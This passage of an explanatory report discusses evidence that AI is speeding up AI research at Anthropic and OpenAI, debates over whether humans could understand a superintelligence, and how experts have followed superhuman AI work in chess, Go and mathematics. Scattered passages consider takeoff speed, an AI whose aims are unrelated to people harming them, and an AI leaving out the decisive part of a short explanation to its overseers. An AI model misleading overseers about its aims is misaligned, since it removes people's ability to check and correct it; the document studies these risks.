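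According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on Anthropic's report about its own work, the AI model Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before Anthropic previewed its coding tool. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in the years 2021 to 2024.

Eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. On those assumptions, each researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive, which is the square root of eight. Research also needs chips, and when Greenblatt's formula accounts for this, the overall speed-up is about 1.8.

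Even that might be too high, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job, and people may now ask for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. After a rough correction for length, Kwa gets a figure for each researcher of about 1.8 to 2.1, though his own best guess is about 2.5. Asking researchers isn't a reliable alternative. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower, although the tools have improved a great deal since then.

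In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the document, and that METR used figures from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. It measured progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building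 AI* (2026). Including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively judged that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways anyway. The tests also mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at choosing which research to do.

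AI may not have caused Anthropic's speedup. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time reasoning models were introduced. These models train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year afterwards, possibly because it adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a programming test with few attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

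On this reading, each company sped up once because of a new technique, and neither speed-up is evidence of an accelerating feedback loop. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the acceleration now. The public evidence isn't really enough to show which view is right.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has released a different kind of data, its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that this loss is the key to understanding how AI advances. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and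 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models and use text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

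The change coincides with the growing use of AI in research, but it may have a more ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once, on chips it had already accumulated. Loss would then drop steeply for a while even if AI had contributed nothing. The commenter, gw, doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

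OpenAI's figures for the preceding years fit that account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The article expresses doubt about this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small.

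Loss also misses a large part of AI progress. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, mainly because of reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives another example: GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing his own company's, which also falls, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He makes the same point about reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could manipulate the measure, since a model that never used the letter Z would have a poor loss but might still be extremely capable.

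Two straight lines can show that progress sped up once, but not that it is still speeding up, as it should in a loop with r above 1. But software progress could be accelerating even if loss falls steadily. Each further reduction in loss normally takes more computing power than the last, so keeping up the same rate may require larger and larger gains in efficiency. To estimate r from these data, researchers would need to know how much computing power each model used and how much human and AI effort went into it.

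### Days, months or years

No current evidence suggests a takeoff within days from AI's present level. In the growth model, doublings that take days come only after a series of longer ones, and only if r stays well above 1 throughout. They also require experiments that finish in hours. gw mentions outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, which rules out a new model of that size every week. This makes a very fast takeoff harder but doesn't rule it out, because a laboratory can improve a finished model much faster by giving it better tools or further training.

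An intelligence explosion that takes months is easier to defend. If AI has already doubled the speed of research at one company while people still do part of the work, full automation could plausibly speed it up several times more. Davidson found METR's assessment a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, and a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards. Progress at Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of how much compute limits progress. But it isn't evidence against the milder view that a shortage of chips would eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic had removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes overall that it "could still go either way".

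If the loop is weak, the same transition could take years, though progress would still be much faster than before. In one of Kwa's examples, computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI makes each researcher 3.5 times as productive. AI research then goes about five times as fast without an intelligence explosion, which would be too fast for many governments to respond in time.

A second speed-up at Anthropic would be much better evidence that r is above 1 than the first. If the company's progress settles at about twice its old pace, a one-off gain from a new training technique could explain the change. If the pace doubles again while computing power grows at its usual rate and nobody can point to a new technique, r is probably above 1, at least for now.

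## Whether humans could understand a superintelligence

The pessimistic argument also assumes that people could not understand a takeoff as it happened. If that is true, a slow takeoff is less reassuring than it sounds, because extra time helps little if people can't understand what they see. But "incomprehensible" can mean at least four things, and people who use the word don't always make clear which they mean.

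People might be unable to predict what a superintelligence would do next, or what its actions would lead to, such as whether it would end up running the world's power stations. They might be unable to follow an explanation of what it was doing, however long and careful. Or they might need a few years to follow the explanation and have only a few days.

A person can fail at one of these and succeed at another. A meteorologist who failed to predict a storm can often explain it afterwards, and bakers knew what yeast would do to dough for thousands of years before anyone could explain why.

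### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

A novice playing a chess master can't tell where the master will move next. If she could, she would play as well as he does, because she could make whatever move he would make in her position. But she can predict fairly reliably that she will lose.

Yudkowsky discussed this puzzle in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences). He knows too little about chess to tell the former world champion Garry Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess either player's next move by picking the one that looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore a belief about how games between the two will end. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure they will get there, and he would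 be just as sure if the friend lived on the other side of town. He only has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, drives competently and knows the way.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind. As an agent gets more capable, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where those actions will lead. Vinge ran into this problem as a fiction writer. He once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

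This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about dice. Suppose a player facing Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, estimates the probability of each legal move before the program makes one. A second program, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. She assigns the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought very unlikely, she should worry, because the move is probably better than she realised, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

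Humans could predict a superintelligence's individual moves in a simple enough game, though few of the things people worry about are that simple. Anybody can learn the best move in every position of noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would play it just as a bright child does.

### What people would need to know

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the same reasoning to real-world AI, arguing that the smarter AI systems are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This helps people predict the outcome only if they know the destination. They know that a chess opponent wants to win, but a superintelligence's aim might be the main thing they don't know about it.

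In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom tried to deal with this by predicting a superintelligence's aims from its builders' values. One could list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time. Each value would be best satisfied by some state of the world, and Bostrom expected the world to settle into one of those states. He also predicted that, whatever its values, a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour.

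Bostrom admitted that this leaves large gaps. Someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure might have no idea what arrangement of matter would do that, or how being part of that arrangement would feel. In that last sense, he wrote, its world could be as incomprehensible to people as the human world is to goldfish. People might still predict much of what it did.

Knowing an agent's aim lets us predict only some of the results of its actions. Yudkowsky could be sure of reaching the airport because that was the purpose of the trip, but someone else who lives in the city can't tell from that purpose whether the car will pass her house. If a superintelligence aims to help people, they can predict a lot about what will happen to them, but if its aim has nothing to do with people, their survival may depend on how it pursues that aim. Arbital suggests that we can sometimes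 guess some of the methods an agent will use. Anyone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, one might make the worrying guess that an AI with almost any large project would need a lot of energy.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, argued in the same discussion that even when something is unpredictable, some outcomes can be more likely than others. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Nielsen thought that predictions about a world run by AI might be much less reliable than ordinary ones and still be useful, if only because people could rule some things out.

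He expected physics and computer science to do much of the ruling out. A superintelligence almost certainly couldn't send signals faster than light. It couldn't build a machine that copies unknown quantum states either, which physicists proved in 1982 from facts they had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people may find further limits without any new physics. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems take impractically long to solve in general. One of them is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. (Limits that mathematicians have only conjectured are less secure, since a superintelligence might refute them.)

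Chaos also limits what a superintelligence could predict. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in its position by about five. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, and no amount of intelligence makes up for it. So a superintelligence could fail to foresee some consequences of its own actions.

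These limits have little bearing on whether people would survive, since an AI that can't exceed the speed of light could still do people a great deal of harm. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would change, and he noted that people are bad at predicting this even for their own society.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility results

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. The proof, which also appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is short. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence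 is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

The proof rules out only a person who predicts all the decisions. Predicting half of them, or only the easy ones, doesn't make someone a superintelligence. The subtitle of the later journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* limits the claim to predicting "all actions". The proof also assumes that the person has no help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same argument about Deep Blue but adds the words "without machine aid". Someone with an exact copy of an AI could often predict what the original would do by giving the copy the same inputs, without becoming any smarter.

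*On Controllability of AI* also allows that people might do better than chance. The theorem therefore adds little to what the novice already knew about the chess master, and it does not show that results are unpredictable.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. Large neural networks already present this difficulty because their outputs depend on billions of numbers. Any explanation of a decision short enough for a person to read leaves out nearly all of them.

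By that standard, though, people can't explain their own decisions. A doctor who says she chose one drug because her patient is allergic to the other leaves out everything that happened in her neurons, but she tells the patient what he needs to know. Yampolskiy's claim is also only about *some* decisions. People could probably accept not understanding why an AI chose a particular layout for a microchip, as long as they understood why it wanted the microchips. A short explanation is dangerous mainly when whoever gives it has a motive to leave out the part that matters. Patients can usually trust their doctors not to do this, but people might have no such reason to trust an AI.

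### Faster minds and better minds

How hard a superintelligence's explanations are to follow may depend on whether it is, in Vinge's terms, weakly or strongly superhuman. To show the limits of speed, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought not, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

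A weakly superhuman mind has only thoughts that a person could have had, so people could in principle follow all of its reasoning, though they might have a lot to catch up on. Vinge's prisoner does 2,700 years of thinking in a day. After a single day, the guards might be like a scholar from around 700 BC who has just received a modern physics textbook. He could probably learn what was in it if he had good teachers, but he would have to start with the notation for numbers, and it would take him years.

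Strong superhumanity might be a different problem. Vinge thought that most speculation assumed the weak kind and that people would predict the future better by thinking about the strong kind, but he found it hard to describe what that would be like. The dog example is evidence that one mind can be better than another in kind, but not that there is another such step above humans. Vinge and several of his critics disagreed in 1998 about whether there is one.

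### The argument about goldfish

Vinge argued that superhuman minds would be to people as people are to goldfish. He reasoned that because goldfish understand nothing about people, people would understand nothing about superhuman minds, and the world those minds made would be unknowable. The critics objected to different parts of this argument. Finney (1998) doubted even the claim about animals, since insects are fairly good at predicting whatever matters to them about people.

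Hanson objected to the inference from goldfish to humans. It seems to assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that no mind can understand one much higher on the scale. Hanson thought that understanding another mind depends mostly on being able to think abstractly and on knowing about minds in general. Unlike goldfish, people can think abstractly, and they have developed several sciences of the mind. He pointed to quantum computers, which people had come to understand surprisingly well after a few years of serious thought. He also argued that humanity isn't limited to what one person can understand, since groups already understand things that none of their members does. Sullivan, another participant, had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747.

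Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, doubted that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to humans. People are slow and have unreliable memories, he wrote, but enough of them with enough time could understand "just about anything important". Researchers can already describe a large "zoo of possible minds" and work out the strengths and weaknesses of each. If superhuman minds are incomprehensible, he argued, then long before most of that zoo has been built, people will start to build minds that nobody can now imagine, and these will be the ones that matter. The sciences of the mind would have missed all the most important concepts because human brains can't grasp them. Hanson found this hard to believe, though he admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

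Hanson's argument explains why goldfish do so badly, but he treats abstraction as something a mind either has or lacks. If abstraction comes in degrees, people might be much better at it than goldfish but still quite poor compared with what is possible.

Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, gave a reason to think there are no higher degrees. In 1936 Turing had described a simple machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. As far as anyone knows, no computer can do more than that, only do it faster. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever Turing's machine does by following its instructions one at a time. Anyone who expects human-level AI already believes that a computer can do what a human mind does. Sullivan saw no reason why the reverse shouldn't also be true: "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". An AI that people were intrinsically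 unable to understand would have to be more than a computer, which seemed to him slightly incoherent.

However, someone can emulate a program without understanding it. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word. A person doing one every second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years, and would then know which word came out but probably not why. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle used this case to argue that computers don't understand anything. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but hardly any of them think the man himself understands Chinese.

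Vinge was struck by how many of the critics disputed that superhuman minds would be unknowable, because most people he had talked to doubted that machines would reach even human level. He had no decisive answer to Hanson, so he fell back on the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He even described a superhuman mind that people might get to know fairly well. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of what goes on in it. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part not much deeper than a person's, which made decisions using vastly better unconscious faculties. Vinge thought such a mind would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

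If Vinge's picture is right, a superintelligence might be easy to talk to but truly unable to explain some of its best decisions, just as people with good intuition often can't explain where their ideas come from. Yampolskiy later made a similar argument.

Near the end of the discussion, Vinge still thought it very likely that the change would be on the scale of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, "or a goldfish", though he said people who had enhanced their own minds might adapt to it easily. Hanson found it hard to object to Vinge's milder wording. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that the world a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, but that Vinge was radical in expecting something like it within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

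### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch has since made a more ambitious version of Sullivan's argument. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. He relies partly on the fact that people can carry out any computation, but he also thinks they can create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In his view, a mind either has this ability in full or lacks it, and a mind that has it can form whatever concepts it needs. Human brains are slow and forgetful, but computers can make up for that. Deutsch argues that anything people couldn't understand even with all the help computers could give would have no explanation at all, and that to believe in such things is to believe in the supernatural.

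Many people find the claim about halfway stages the hardest to accept. DragonGod, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued, much as Deutsch does, that a motivated human with enough time and a laptop could grasp anything. A commenter asked whether this was true of somebody with an IQ of 70, then of 80, then of 90, and at what point it became true. It is odd that nobody can say where the line runs if there is a sharp one, and if the ability instead comes in degrees, there may be room for more of it above the cleverest human. Another commenter suggested that even an ant's brain can in theory compute anything. DragonGod replied that it might, but that universal learning depends on software that ants don't have. This seems right, but it means that the theory of computation can't settle whether humans have that software either.

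The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that humans can't understand some things, including the link between the brain and consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys are closed to theories that humans find easy, and McGinn sees no reason to think that humans, whose brains also evolved, are an exception. People study consciousness by introspection, which reveals nothing about the brain, and they study the brain with their senses, which never reveal consciousness. He thinks that an ordinary natural property of the brain connects the two, but that humans can't form a concept of it. If McGinn is right, Deutsch is wrong to conclude that anything beyond human explanation would have to be supernatural.

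Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, let alone the answer, whereas humans understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. This reply is fair for consciousness but less helpful for superintelligence. If there are questions humans can't even ask, they haven't noticed them, and a superintelligence might spend most of its time on them.

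It is hard to imagine evidence that would settle the dispute, because a problem humans can never solve looks just like one they haven't solved yet. People have come to understand one baffling thing after another, which seems to favour Deutsch. But until AI began to produce new mathematics, every explanation anyone had seen came from a human, so it is hardly surprising that humans could follow them. Deutsch may be right, but anyone planning for a takeoff shouldn't count on it.

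### Understanding that comes too late

Whether humans could in principle understand a superintelligence may not matter much to people in the middle of a takeoff. One reply to DragonGod accepted that it was legitimate to ask whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand, but called the question unimportant for the risk from AI. Another imagined a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The lord could learn the recipe in an afternoon, but that doesn't protect his walls if nobody has taught it to him and he has no idea what is going on.

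Sullivan thought people could eventually understand a superintelligence in detail, but he conceded that the understanding "might be obsolete when it came". He compared people to an old computer chip trying to break codes that a far newer chip generates and changes every day.

How far people would fall behind depends partly on how much easier it is to understand a discovery than to make it. It is usually much easier. Students learn in a year what mathematicians took centuries to work out. Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 AI researchers at human speed, and a person needs an hour to understand what took one of them a hundred hours to find. A thousand people reading full time could then keep up. If the amount of research doubled every month, the laboratory would need about a million readers after ten months, and it couldn't train them in a field that was changing so quickly. If it doubled every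 year, the laboratory would need only two thousand readers after the first year, and might manage to find them. Extra readers also help less than these numbers suggest, because later ideas build on earlier ones, and a person who needs all of this month's ideas to understand next month's can't save time by giving half of them to a colleague.

The ability to understand everything "in principle, given time" would be almost useless in a takeoff of days but quite useful in one of several years. In a takeoff of months, much depends on what people need to understand, which is far less than everything. For example, a government deciding whether a laboratory may continue needs to know whether the latest system has the aims its makers intended, and the answer might fit on a page. It doesn't need to know the details of each new training method.

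A one-page answer leaves out nearly everything, however, so the government would have to check it or trust its author. If an AI wrote it, officials would need to know something about the AI's aims before they could believe what it told them about its aims. They would have a better chance of avoiding this circularity if researchers had already developed independent ways to check such answers, working before takeoff on systems that changed slowly enough to study.

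## Whether people can follow superhuman results in games and mathematics

AI already beats every human at chess and Go, and in autumn 2026 it solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. So far, experts who studied these moves and proofs have usually made progress in understanding them, often within weeks, so work is not incomprehensible simply because it is superhuman. But AI is now producing results faster than people can study them.

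### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It became much stronger than any person, but it can't explain its moves in words. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025) examines whether AlphaZero had ideas that people lacked and whether people could learn them.

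AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with those along a worse line it had considered, and looked for patterns that reliably separated the two. Each pattern was a candidate chess concept. They discarded the concepts that human games already seemed to contain. Then they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each remaining concept, and discarded any concept that didn't help the weaker version find the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind.

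In the last stage, four top grandmasters each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a few of the surviving concepts. The researchers then showed them how AlphaZero would have continued, and tested them on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often after the lesson, though some improved much more than others. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

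The size of the gain is very uncertain because the study tested only four players on a small number of positions. It had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The selection of concepts is a bigger limitation. The study kept only those that a weaker program could learn, which probably removed many that people could not have learned. It therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many. The players also learned from examples rather than stated principles, so they may have gained good intuitions that they couldn't explain.

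### What Go professionals learned

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and uses a modern Go program to estimate the quality of each. Move quality rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, although the study does not establish whether these new moves caused the improvement.

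The professionals seem to have learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions, rather than just memorising moves the programs often played. When the researchers left out every human move that matched the program's choice, the remaining moves had still become much better.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), helps to explain how they learned it. From 2016, professionals could study AlphaGo's games, but seeing its moves doesn't seem to have helped them much. They improved once they could use programs that also showed the continuations the software had analysed and its estimated chances of winning, apparently because access to a superhuman player's reasoning taught them more than its moves did.

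### Checking a proof and understanding it

A Go player can copy a strong move without knowing why it is strong. Similarly, mathematicians can now use a theorem whose proof no person understands yet, because a computer can check that the proof is correct.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code was 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line every ten seconds, without stopping, would take more than five years.

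Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that several checking programs had accepted it by that evening. The next day, Lean's users and developers certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). People still had to make sure that the code proved the right theorem, but they only needed to understand the theorem's short statement to do this. Experts had already vetted the wording in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

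The Lean and Mathlib communities had "full confidence" in the result but still looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Others began to make reading aids. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of the code's 175,187 files. It uses a classifier to guess which field of mathematics each file belongs to, but the guesses agree with a language model's reading only about half the time.

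A version with 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed this one as well. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five working weeks. They might still not understand it, because code for a proof checker spells out steps that any mathematician would skip, and it may give little sign of which steps contain the new ideas. But the shorter version shows that most of the original's length had nothing to do with the theorem's difficulty.

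### How long understanding takes

OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove it for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her first impressions in a blog post (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She complained that the paper was so badly written "it's impossible to read it without AI help", and she called one of its central constructions "alien craziness". According to Aaronson, it appeared that almost none of the 372 proofs had yet been understood by any human.

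Less than four weeks later, Moshkovitz was lecturing on this proof. Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, says she had studied it with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The people best qualified to understand the proof learned it well enough to teach it, but they needed an AI's help.

In another case, people found easier proofs almost immediately. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommended a simpler proof by Ryan O'Donnell to anyone who wanted to understand the result, and mentioned another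 by Shiva Kintali. A month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively.

So people don't always have to follow an AI's proof to understand its result. The first proof may be much more complicated than necessary, and once people know a statement is true, they can look for an easier one. Nobody knows how many of the other results have an easier proof.

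People can also learn what they need to know about a result without understanding its proof. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out how large an input must be before its algorithm saves any time (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). On every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, the algorithm tries all the possibilities. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could hold an input large enough for the algorithm to help. OpenAI's paper doesn't give this figure. Szeider didn't judge whether the proof was correct, but the calculation was enough to show that people shouldn't expect practical consequences from this algorithm.

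Anthropic had its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. In the process, Claude generated 14 million tokens, or fragments of words, which would take roughly 700 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, but the paper still went online eleven days later with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

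The lag can almost disappear if whoever has the result is willing to wait before announcing it. In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. It had already shared the proof with four researchers at MIT and Stanford. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain the proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, dated within days of the announcement. They divide the argument into four main steps and relate each to existing mathematics. They, too, used AI to understand the proof.

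Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, hadn't yet understood the proof himself. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he explains that he believed it because a computer had checked it and other experts had understood it. Most people already depend on others in this way for nearly all of science. This works if they have good reason to trust the experts and there are enough of them.

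### More results than readers

When AI makes a discovery, people may need longer to understand it than the AI needed to make it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the company's October release took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro, one of its paid services, uses in three hours of thinking. The Unique Games proof may have taken far more than the average. If each of the 372 results occupied four experts for four weeks, understanding them all would take more than a century of one person's working time.

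The world has enough mathematicians to share that work and finish it quickly, but only a few know enough about any particular problem, and new results keep arriving. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Earlier that month, Aaronson had wondered "when if ever we'll have time to digest it all".

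AI laboratories have begun to treat explaining results as a separate job from producing them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says that the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. This reverses the long-standing norm that authors understand and have verified the arguments in their own papers, a norm described in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an independent advisory group. With AI, someone can now produce a correct argument without being able to understand or verify it.

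STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Nobody may now put their name on more than five submissions. Authors must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work, mainly so that the committee can tell whether they understand it. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

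The rules are good evidence that experts in the field think authors are submitting papers they don't fully understand. The number of submissions is weaker evidence, since AI also helps people who understand their work to write it up faster. The committee hasn't measured how many authors can't explain their results, and it describes baffled speakers at the conference only as a possibility. The videos may give it a better idea of how common the problem is.

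### Why mathematics is an easier case

Experts have followed superhuman mathematics fairly well, which counts against the view that people could never understand what a superhuman mind produces. This doesn't settle the philosophical dispute about whether human understanding has limits, because these AI systems may be only slightly better than the best mathematicians, or better mainly because they are faster. People had also chosen most of the famous problems, so they already understood the questions and could recognise an answer.

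A proof is also unusually convenient to study, because it doesn't change while people read it and taking another month usually does no serious harm. If an AI is running a company or a weapons programme, people who take another month may understand a decision only after its effects have become permanent. Physical Superintelligence could show its proof to experts before announcing it, but an AI that acts on its own conclusions may not wait for anyone to read them.

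The mathematicians also had the AI's cooperation. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of one part of the Unique Games proof, Astra assembled one for her from claims scattered across the paper. Neither Astra nor OpenAI had any obvious reason to mislead her, and Lean let her colleagues check the proof without trusting either of them. People have no equivalent of Lean for checking what an AI tells them about its own aims. Experts agreed in advance on a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has stated as precisely what it would mean for an AI to treat people well, let alone proved that a particular system will do so.

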